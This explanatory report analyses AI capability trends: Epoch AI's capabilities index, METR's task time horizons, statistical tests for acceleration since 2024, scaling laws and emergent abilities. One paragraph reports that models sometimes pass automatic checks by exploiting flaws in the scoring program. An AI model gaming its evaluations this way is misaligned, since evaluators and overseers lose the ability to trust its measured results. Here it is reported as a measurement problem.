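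However, a single number hides differences between skills. Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for mathematics, programming and cybersecurity, but these cannot show which skill has improved fastest because, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the method scales all of them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

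Ho and colleagues note that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing the questions. Some scores come from the models' developers, who can pick the flattering ones. Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that it limits this problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

Ho and colleagues had data on only a handful of models from 2019 to 2022, so they started their main analysis in 2023. When they included the older results, GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.6 times the step before it, although many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that notable models released between the two made GPT-5 seem like a smaller advance. They warn that the estimates for the oldest models are especially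 unreliable, so the index is a poor guide to anything before 2023.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's scale uses an easily understood unit, the time a person needs to complete a task. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on tasks from RE-Bench and HCAST and on 66 new, shorter tasks. They then gave the same tasks to AI models and recorded how often each model succeeded. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning that its estimated success rate was 50% on tasks that take people that long.

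A model rarely has a success rate of exactly 50% on any group of tasks, so METR fits a logistic curve to all of its results:

log-odds of success = s × log₂(h ÷ t)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and s is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. If t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the success rate is 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as a version of the statistical theory behind the ECI. The main difference is that a task's difficulty comes from timing people rather than from other models' scores.

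For a model with a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the curve gives these success rates:

| Time a person needs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 64 hours | 8% |

METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve. The log-odds of an 80% success rate are 1.39, and 1.39 ÷ 0.6 is 2.3, so halving 4 hours 2.3 times gives the 80% horizon, about 48 minutes. With a slope of 1 instead of 0.6, the same model would have an 80% horizon of 92 minutes. Two models with equal 50% horizons can therefore differ a lot in the length of task someone could reasonably give them.

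Horizons at high success rates also depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If its 50% horizon is 4 hours, its success rate then halves with every further 4 hours, and its 80% horizon is 77 minutes instead of 48. At 99% success, which many businesses would want, the horizon is about 3.5 minutes instead of just over one. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis with a Bayesian model, claims that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten. Forecasters should treat the 80% horizons as much less certain than the 50% horizons.

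### What can shift a time horizon

A computer could score all 170 tasks in the original collection. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that reinforcement learning works best on this kind of task, so time horizons may have grown faster there than in work whose quality is hard to check. The time a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to its difficulty for AI. Some simple spatial problems take people very little time but defeat AI systems, while other jobs would take people extremely long and an AI system hardly any time.

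*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalyzed the current 228 tasks and found that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relation has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Steady progress could therefore seem to change pace as a model's horizon crosses that range. Results on short tasks also affect the estimates for long ones. Counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and reaches 50% success at a shorter task length.

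The recorded times depend on who did the work. On tasks from the maintenance of METR's own code, its staff were about ten times as fast as outside experts. A gap that was the same for every task would multiply all the horizons by the same number and leave their growth rate unchanged, but one that was larger for long tasks would change the growth rate too. Timing people is also expensive. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difficulty of tasks from AI models' results and then converts it into human time, which could extend the scale to benchmarks on which nobody has timed people.

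METR has the fewest tasks at the longest lengths, so a few successes or failures can change a strong model's estimate a lot. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A correction to the calculation in March 2026 also lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes in January, and a later estimate was 293 minutes.

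Cheating is also a problem, because a model can sometimes pass an automatic check without doing the work, for example by finding a flaw in the scoring program. In June 2026 METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not consider the figures robust. The effect can be large even if cheating is uncommon. If stricter scoring cut the success rate of the model with the 4-hour horizon from 50% to 40% on 4-hour tasks, and shifted the log-odds of success by the same amount at every other length, its horizon would drop to two and a half hours.

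### Does capability have a natural axis?

Critics of both scales argue that differences in general AI capability can't be compared the way differences in temperature can, where a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same size as one from 20 to 30. There may be no fact about whether one gap between models is twice as large as another, and if so, it makes no sense to ask whether general capability has grown steadily. The psychologist Joel Michell has long made a similar objection to intelligence tests.

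On the ECI, the distances between models depend on the assumption that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape. Someone could replace abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 with their exponentials, 2.7, 7.4, 20.1 and 54.6, and bend every benchmark's curve to match. Every predicted score would stay the same, but steady progress would become rapid acceleration. Both versions fit the data equally well, and people prefer the first because its curves are simpler.

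Time horizons have a real unit and a real zero, but minutes of work are not units of capability either. METR estimates a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would be a larger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is 1.3 doublings, which is much more plausible. Critics add that the time people need for a task tends to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them. Time horizons might therefore rise exponentially because of this property of human work, while AI systems improve at a constant rate. Consistent with this, each doubling of the horizon goes with a gain of about 6 percentage points in the share of METR's tasks that models solve.

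The tests also change along with the models. Many benchmarks from 2024 onwards involve mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. In the ECI data, these newer benchmarks also have steeper slopes on average than older ones. A bend in the index around that time could therefore come partly from the change in tests. METR's longer tasks may have had a similar effect on time horizons. If so, a bend on both scales is weaker evidence than it seems.

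Epoch AI says the ECI is linear, so a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, although it grants that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. Ho and colleagues offer some evidence that the exact curve matters little. They replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-out scores about equally well. The objection about shape remains, because the new version also gave every benchmark the same kind of curve.

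The two scales also agree fairly well with each other. Differences in ability on Ho and colleagues' scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Both scales therefore seem to measure something that many tests have in common. But their agreement can't show which units are right, because the relation is a straight line only after taking the logarithm of the time horizon.

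The objection is much weaker for narrow tasks. Being good at chess is nearly the same as winning games, so a rating that predicts wins measures most of what people mean by skill. There is no agreed equivalent of winning for general capability. Early thermometers posed a similar problem, since mercury and alcohol expand differently as they warm. Physicists solved it with a theory of heat, but AI researchers have no comparable theory.

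A scale can be useful for forecasting even if it is not the true one. Epoch AI converts ECI values back into expected scores on each benchmark, so a forecast of the index is also a forecast of test results that anyone can check. Only later results can show which scale's trend was better to extend. Some comparisons hold on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. For example, a new model that matches the best model of a year earlier is a year behind the frontier.

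## Statistical tests for a change of pace since 2022

Publicly released models have improved faster since 2024 than before on both the ECI and METR's time horizon. The size of the change is much less certain than its direction. It depends on where the data start, which tests the researcher includes and what shape of curve they fit.

### The 2024 bend in the ECI

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace by fitting a straight line that could bend once. It extended the index back to December 2021 and covered 149 models, which gave 17 successive records. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend, and the squared errors were smallest for 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

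A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them on AIC and BIC, two standard scores that penalize each extra parameter. Both favored the bent line, AIC by odds of about 13 to 1 and BIC by about 6 to 1. When Epoch AI randomly resampled the records 2,000 times, the bent line scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. This is fairly good evidence for so few data points, but probably a little weaker than the odds suggest. A search through thousands of dates for the best bend will sometimes find one in pure noise, and the penalty for one extra parameter doesn't fully account for that.

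The 90% intervals are wide: 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier rate, 13 to 18 for the later rate, and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one. The interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

The earlier rate of 8 points a year is less certain than the later one because it averages very uneven progress before the bend. The best score rose by almost 15 points between December 2021 and March 2022, by 7 points over the following year, and by only 1.5 points in the thirteen months after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The early jump may not be real, since the uncertainty interval for the first record, DeepMind's Gopher, runs from 82 to 110. Epoch AI advises caution with all estimates from before 2023, although it found much the same result without them.

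The first reasoning model came out in September 2024, after the whole 90% interval for the date of the bend, although many people attribute the acceleration to reasoning models. This mismatch may be because Epoch AI required the two line segments to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a faster rate, the fitted line would have to bend early to reach the higher level.

Epoch AI's later analysis, based on data from 1 September 2026, supports this explanation. It fits one line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the record-setting models without reasoning. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. When the first reasoning models appeared, their line was already 4.7 points above the other. If extended backwards, the lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed.

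The jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. By June 2026 the reasoning line was 18 points above where the older line would have been. The jump accounts for only about a quarter of that gap, and the faster rate accounts for the rest.

But reasoning is probably not the whole cause. The best score among models without reasoning rose by about 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and then by about 11 points a year until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI treats every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the two groups overlap for less than six months. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of other changes at about the same time.

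### METR's doubling times

Epoch AI applied the same method to METR's time horizons and found a similar acceleration, with exponential growth becoming 40% faster in October 2024.

METR reports growth as a doubling time, which depends heavily on the first year included. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives doubling times of about 196 days for data since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table compares these with estimates from straight lines fitted to the logarithms of the record horizons in the older version of METR's data, which Epoch AI reproduces. The ranges are 95% intervals.

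| Data since | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 | Doubling time, older version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 188 days (176–200) |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 172 days (152–200) |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 140 days (123–162) |

In both versions, the doubling time gets shorter as the start date gets later, which points to an acceleration. If growth had been constant, a later start would make the estimate less certain but would not push it in one direction. Growth since 2024 is 2.2 times as fast as the average since 2019 in the newer version, but only 1.3 times as fast in the older one. The two versions cover largely the same models, so much of the difference probably comes from the choice of tasks.

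Measuring from 2024 also makes the recent rate look higher, because that start follows a lull. In the older version, GPT-4 Turbo set a record of 8.6 minutes in November 2023 that no model beat until June 2024. A forecaster who chooses the starting year after seeing the graph is likely to choose a low point.

The intervals in the table reflect only how the records scatter around each line, not the error in the horizons themselves, which is large for the longest horizons. The older version gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval from 109 to 1,225. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 522 days earlier, had a horizon of 19 minutes. Growth between these two models implies a doubling time of 132 days, but it would be 205 days at the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.5 and 86 days at the upper end.

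### Could the tests have caused the bend?

The trend bends in 2024 on both scales, but the scales may share a flaw. METR's collection combines very short software tasks, which make up roughly the easiest quarter, with much longer ones. The best models completed most of the short tasks at about the time the trend bends, so later gains had to come from the longer tasks.

Success can rise faster on long tasks than on short ones because many steps all have to go right. If a model's success rate on a single step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a task of 20 such steps rises from 12% to 36%. Steady improvement could therefore look like a speed-up when models move from short tasks to long ones.

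The ECI is partly protected from this problem because it estimates a separate slope for each benchmark. A steeper new benchmark won't distort the trend as long as all benchmarks follow logistic curves. If they don't, the new kinds of test that appeared from 2024 onwards could have distorted the index too.

This objection weakens the evidence for a large acceleration. Switching to new benchmarks can bend the trend when they arrive, but it less clearly explains why the ECI kept rising at the faster rate for two years afterward, as still newer benchmarks replaced them.

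### Eight curves on four measures

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, from April 2026, is the most thorough test so far. In it, Epoch AI compared eight curves, because a bent line is only one way to describe a speed-up.

| Curve | What happens to the yearly gain |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Stays constant |
| Two separate lines | One constant gain for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Line with at most one bend | Changes once, or not at all |
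| Logarithmic acceleration | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of the time elapsed |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | Rises without limit as a fixed date approaches |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to four measures: the ECI, starting with GPT-3.5 in March 2022; the logarithm of METR's time horizon; a mathematics index built from models' answers to individual questions on tests ranging from school competition problems to FrontierMath; and a measure from the second version of WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems.

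The curve that best fits past data does not always predict best, so Epoch AI scored the curves on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted every curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the errors on later models. It then added the next model, fitted the curves again and repeated the process to the end of the record. The main score was the typical error on models released within six months of the last one used in the fit. Epoch AI chose this six-month window in advance, as a compromise between a forecast long enough to be useful and the short record available for testing.

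Epoch AI also checked whether the winning curve depended on a single model. It repeated the comparison, each time leaving out one observation or, for daily series, a consecutive tenth of the data. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

The tests strongly favoured acceleration over a straight line fitted to data since 2023 on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Across the three measures, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. The broad conclusions held when Epoch AI used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead of only record-setting models.

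The two lines did well partly because of hindsight. In June 2024, when the ECI test begins, no forecaster could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because none existed yet. The result is good evidence that the pace changed, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the change.

Several of the other accelerating curves also performed well, and the record is too short to choose between them, though their forecasts differ widely. For example, an index might rise by 6 points a year for two years and then by 14 points a year for two more. The quadratic curve 2t + 2t², where t is the time in years, also reaches 12 points after two years and 40 after four. Over those four years the two paths are never more than 2 points apart, which is less than the uncertainty in most models' scores. If both continue, they are 6 points apart after five years and 16 after six.

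### The exception and what it suggests

WeirdML showed no acceleration. A single straight line predicted its scores best, even though the test covers many of the same models. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in their recent reinforcement learning. The result also fits the idea that changing tests caused the bend elsewhere, since WeirdML is a single benchmark. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real bend.

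The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming. AI companies have deliberately worked on both, and the answers are easy to check automatically. Epoch AI therefore warns that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models, including the two ranked highest on the ECI, failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real work tasks. The index can therefore rise quickly while large gaps remain elsewhere. Earlier models may have done much worse on these tasks, so the result doesn't show that progress on them has been slow. The evidence supports an acceleration in mathematics and programming, but it is unclear how far it applies to other skills.

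### A temporary boost?

Some forecasters accept that the pace increased but expect the effect to fade. They argue that companies started with very little reinforcement learning and could expand it quickly at low cost. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computation for pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from text, and 1 unit for reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning a hundredfold, to 100 units, only roughly doubles the total. The next tenfold increase takes the total from 200 units to 1,100, which is much harder to afford. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power.

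Companies may have used up much of this cheap growth by mid-2025. Epoch AI estimates in its model notes that the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, used about 10% as much computation as pre-training. A slide that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 implied about 100%, although Epoch AI treats that as an upper limit. If cheap growth was the main cause of the acceleration, progress should have slowed over the following year.

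The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) showed no sign of a slowdown more than a year after xAI released Grok 4, though one could still come. The record score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Other companies may have had more room to improve than xAI, or another source of progress may have taken over.

### Records on the ECI up to summer 2026

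The record ECI scores set by reasoning models stayed close to a straight line for almost two years. The table shows Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026 and each score's distance from the fitted line.

| Model | Release | ECI | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | −0.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | −0.4 |
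| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | +1.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | +0.5 |

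The largest gap between a score and the line is 2.2 points, or less than two months of progress. A line fitted to these models will pass close to them, but a strong curve in either direction would still produce long runs of scores on one side of the line. The longest run is four records below the line, from June to November 2025, and three of those were within about 1 point of it.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a step or a steeper slope?

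Progress may have sped up again in spring 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR tested an early version in March and estimated its time horizon at at least 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Six or seven weeks of growth would raise that to about 15 hours at METR's 131-day doubling time, or about 17 hours at the 89-day doubling time.

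The measured figure is therefore consistent with both existing trends. But it is only a lower limit, and it falls in the range where METR considers its tasks unreliable. The true horizon could be far higher, and we can't tell from METR's data whether Mythos was an ordinary advance, a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

Epoch AI's table has no ECI score for Mythos Preview, but it does cover the public models that followed. At first the record among these models fell behind the line, whereas it should have moved further and further above it if Mythos had marked a lasting change across the industry. Claude Fable 5 was half a point above the line in June, and none of the models in the table released over the next two months beat its score, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. By the end of August the record was 2.7 points below the line, a little over two months behind schedule.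 This counts against an immediate and general speed-up, though public models can trail unreleased ones by several months.

### Claude Fable 5.2

The index then rose quickly. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 in September was 1.7 points above the line, within the usual scatter. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174.

This score is almost certainly on the revised scale. Fable 5.2 came out five days after Epoch AI announced the Bayesian model, and Bogaart and colleagues give Astra's score as 169, up from 167. They report that the revision changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. The published trend line uses the old scale, so a direct comparison probably overstates how far Fable 5.2 is ahead of the trend.

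The old line predicts a score of 168 for 9 November, and the next record should fall between about 164 and 174 with 90% probability. Fable 5.2's reported score is 6 points above the line, at the top of that range. If the revision raised its score by 1 or 2 points, as it did for Astra, the real gap is 4 to 5 points, or about three and a half to four months of progress, which is still about twice the largest earlier gap.

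A comparison with Astra avoids the problem, because both scores are on the revised scale. Fable 5.2 came out 67 days after Astra and scored 5 points higher, compared with the 2.6 points expected at the usual pace. The extra 2.4 points equal two months of progress at that pace. Bogaart and colleagues call the score notable but "just one data point".

The measurement also adds some doubt. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) argues that the revised index depends on how it treats perfect scores. On a logistic curve, a score of 100% would imply unlimited ability, so a calculation may have to replace it with a slightly lower figure. That figure matters most for the strongest models, which get perfect scores most often.

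Under AI Impacts' rule of thumb, one fast step is not enough reason to abandon the old trend. The next few record models should be more informative. If Fable 5.2 was a one-off step, they will follow a line that is a few points higher but still rises by 14 points a year. If the pace has doubled to 28 points a year, the gap between the record and that line will grow by a little over 1 point a month. After about four months the gap would be almost 5 points, or about half the width of the 90% range, which would be hard to dismiss as ordinary scatter.

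## Scaling experiments and abilities that appear suddenly

A new model usually uses more compute, more data and better methods than the one before, so release records can't show how much each contributes. Researchers can separate these effects by training many models in the same way and changing only the size, data and compute. In these experiments, error at predicting text falls very smoothly as scale increases. Researchers disagree about whether particular abilities develop just as smoothly.

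### The scaling law

For the best-known experiment of this kind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models at DeepMind. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They learned from 5 to 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This formula summarizes the results:

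L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

The loss L measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln(p), in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.3 nats means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 10%. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training. A and B set how large these extra losses are, and α and β set how fast they shrink as model size and training increase.

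The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from a chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the fit worse. Their values are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

The table applies these constants to models with 20 training tokens per parameter, which is close to the best ratio for a given compute budget. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so each row uses ten times as much compute as the one above.

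| Training compute (operations) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Fall in loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | | 8.0% |
| 1.2 × 10²¹ | 3.2 billion | 63 billion | 2.29 | 0.24 | 10.1% |
| 1.2 × 10²² | 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 0.16 | 11.9% |
| 1.2 × 10²³ | 32 billion | 632 billion | 2.03 | 0.11 | 13.2% |
| 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.96 | 0.07 | 14.2% |

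Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining loss above the floor of 1.82, so the absolute improvement shrinks with each step. No row shows a jump. The last two rows are extrapolations, because the largest models in the experiment had about 16 billion parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their extrapolation on a large model. Their results implied that DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was too big for the 300 billion tokens it was trained on. They used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, over 7 points more than Gopher. The corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher. This small difference in loss accompanied a large difference in test scores, although Chinchilla's training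 also included a few other improvements.

Researchers can still draw the wrong conclusion from a smooth curve. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted similar curves and concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2. They attribute part of the disagreement to Kaplan's use of a single training schedule for all models, which made short training runs look less effective than they could have been.

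The lowest loss that scaling could reach is also uncertain. For the largest model in the table, more scale could remove 0.14 nats of loss under the corrected constants, or 0.20 under the original constants before rounding. The second estimate is about 40% higher, even though the two fits give similar losses for models of the size in the experiment.

### Abilities missing from small models

Some test scores do not improve smoothly as loss falls. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. As models grow, the score stays near the level of random guessing, then rises well above it past some threshold.

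"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" uses arithmetic as one of its main examples. Models were shown a few solved problems, then asked to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, with the 13-billion-parameter version. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. The ability to add and subtract four- or five-digit numbers appeared only in the largest GPT-3, which used about 13 times as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter version.

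When scores stay flat as models grow, experts can also misjudge the cause. Given only one solved example, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later succeeded at the task with a similar design and about eight times as much compute.

The model size at which an ability appears can differ from one model family to another. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not. Better data or training methods may explain the difference. A forecast that an ability will need a certain model size can therefore be wrong even if the ability does appear suddenly as models grow.

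### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. On most arithmetic tests, an answer with one wrong digit scores the same as nonsense. So a model can get better at every digit for a long time before it gets many whole answers right.

The effect is strong when a task has many steps, as METR's longer tasks do. The table assumes that each step has the same chance of success, that the steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the result.

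| Accuracy on each step | Average steps right out of 20 | All 5 steps right | All 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 95% | 82% |

Suppose a model's accuracy on each step of a task rises from 80% to 99%, an improvement of less than a quarter. If the steps are independent, its success rate on complete 20-step tasks rises from about 1% to 82%. The change is less abrupt on five-step tasks, where the success rate rises from about 33% to 95%. Real steps are rarely independent, because one error may cause others, and a model may also notice a mistake and correct it.

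Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will, in more than a third of attempts, score zero on a test of 100 questions. Researchers might then report that the ability is absent, when they didn't ask enough questions to detect it.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. They predicted how GPT-3's results would change under different scoring rules and confirmed the predictions on tasks with supposedly emergent abilities. They also checked predictions about scoring rules against results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tasks. Lastly, they made abilities seem to emerge in image-processing networks by choosing suitable measures. This last test shows that scoring can produce a jump on its own, but not that it produced every reported jump.

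Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the probability models gave to the correct answers was rising even while the usual scores stayed flat. But they considered this an incomplete explanation of the jumps, because it did not let them predict when the scores would rise. Some of the jumps were also on multiple-choice tests, which have no partly correct answers that could have gone without credit.

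Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, raise a separate problem. Tests like the arithmetic one begin with a few solved examples, so a jump may mean that larger models learn better from examples, not that they have acquired each skill separately. If so, jumps on many tasks could have a single cause, and counting them as independent surprises would make progress look less predictable than it is.

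### What the scoring argument leaves standing

For many uses, the all-or-nothing score is the right one. A program that crashes on its last line is of little use to a customer, even if 19 of its 20 parts are correct. Someone worried about cyberattacks needs to know when a model will complete a whole attack. Smooth improvement on each step makes the change in usefulness easier to foresee, but does not slow it.

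Some jumps also persist when researchers give partial credit. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, measured the probability that models assigned to the right answer on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. They still found a flat stretch followed by a rise, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain the jumps in these cases.

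Changes inside a model can also be abrupt. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one place in a text to another. By altering a small set of them, the researchers brought out an ability before it appeared naturally in training. They also cite experiments in which models learn simple algorithms and the training loss itself plateaus, then drops suddenly.

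The overall loss can fall smoothly despite such breaks because it averages over so many tokens. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and a model learns it suddenly, so that its loss on those tokens falls by 2 nats. Its overall loss falls by only 0.00002 nats, far too little to notice. Thousands of small breakthroughs at different times can add up to a smooth curve.

Chance also affects when an ability appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* confirms earlier findings that models of the same size can have different abilities, depending on the random numbers used to start training. Companies rarely train their largest models twice, so a jump in ability between two sizes may partly be luck. A forecaster would do better to estimate the probability that a model of a given size will have an ability than to predict the exact size at which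 it will appear.

The dispute has narrowed, but the 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The evidence supports Schaeffer and colleagues on long tasks with strict scoring, such as arithmetic, but not the stronger claim that every jump disappears with a better measure.

### Predicting test scores from scale

A practical test of forecasting is to predict a larger model's scores from those of smaller ones. In Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), Owen did this by fitting S-shaped curves to the results of weaker models. When he extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks.

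Averages are easier to predict because some of the errors cancel out. If the errors on single tasks were independent, averaging 23 tasks would reduce the error from 18 points to about 4. The actual error of 6 points suggests that the errors are partly correlated across tasks. An 18-point error is large enough to make a model that fails most of the time look like one that succeeds about half the time.

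Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied scaling using existing models instead of training new ones. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. One general factor explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three factors explained about 97%. Within each family, the general factor rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but families differed in how much ability they gained from the same compute.

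They then used these factors to predict scores on four of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They fitted S-shaped curves to the scores of weaker models, many of which did only slightly better than chance, and the curves predicted the stronger models' scores well. Predictions from training compute alone were much worse. With so many models on the graph, the apparent jumps were steep but smooth rises. A series of only five models can easily miss the steep part.

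Ruan and colleagues also published their curves in May 2024 and checked them against 20 models released afterwards, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. This is stronger evidence than a fit to known results, but the check covered only a few months, ending on 1 September 2024, eleven days before the first reasoning model came out. The method also needs a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks to predict its score on the harder task, so a forecaster must first predict those benchmark scores if the model hasn't been trained yet.

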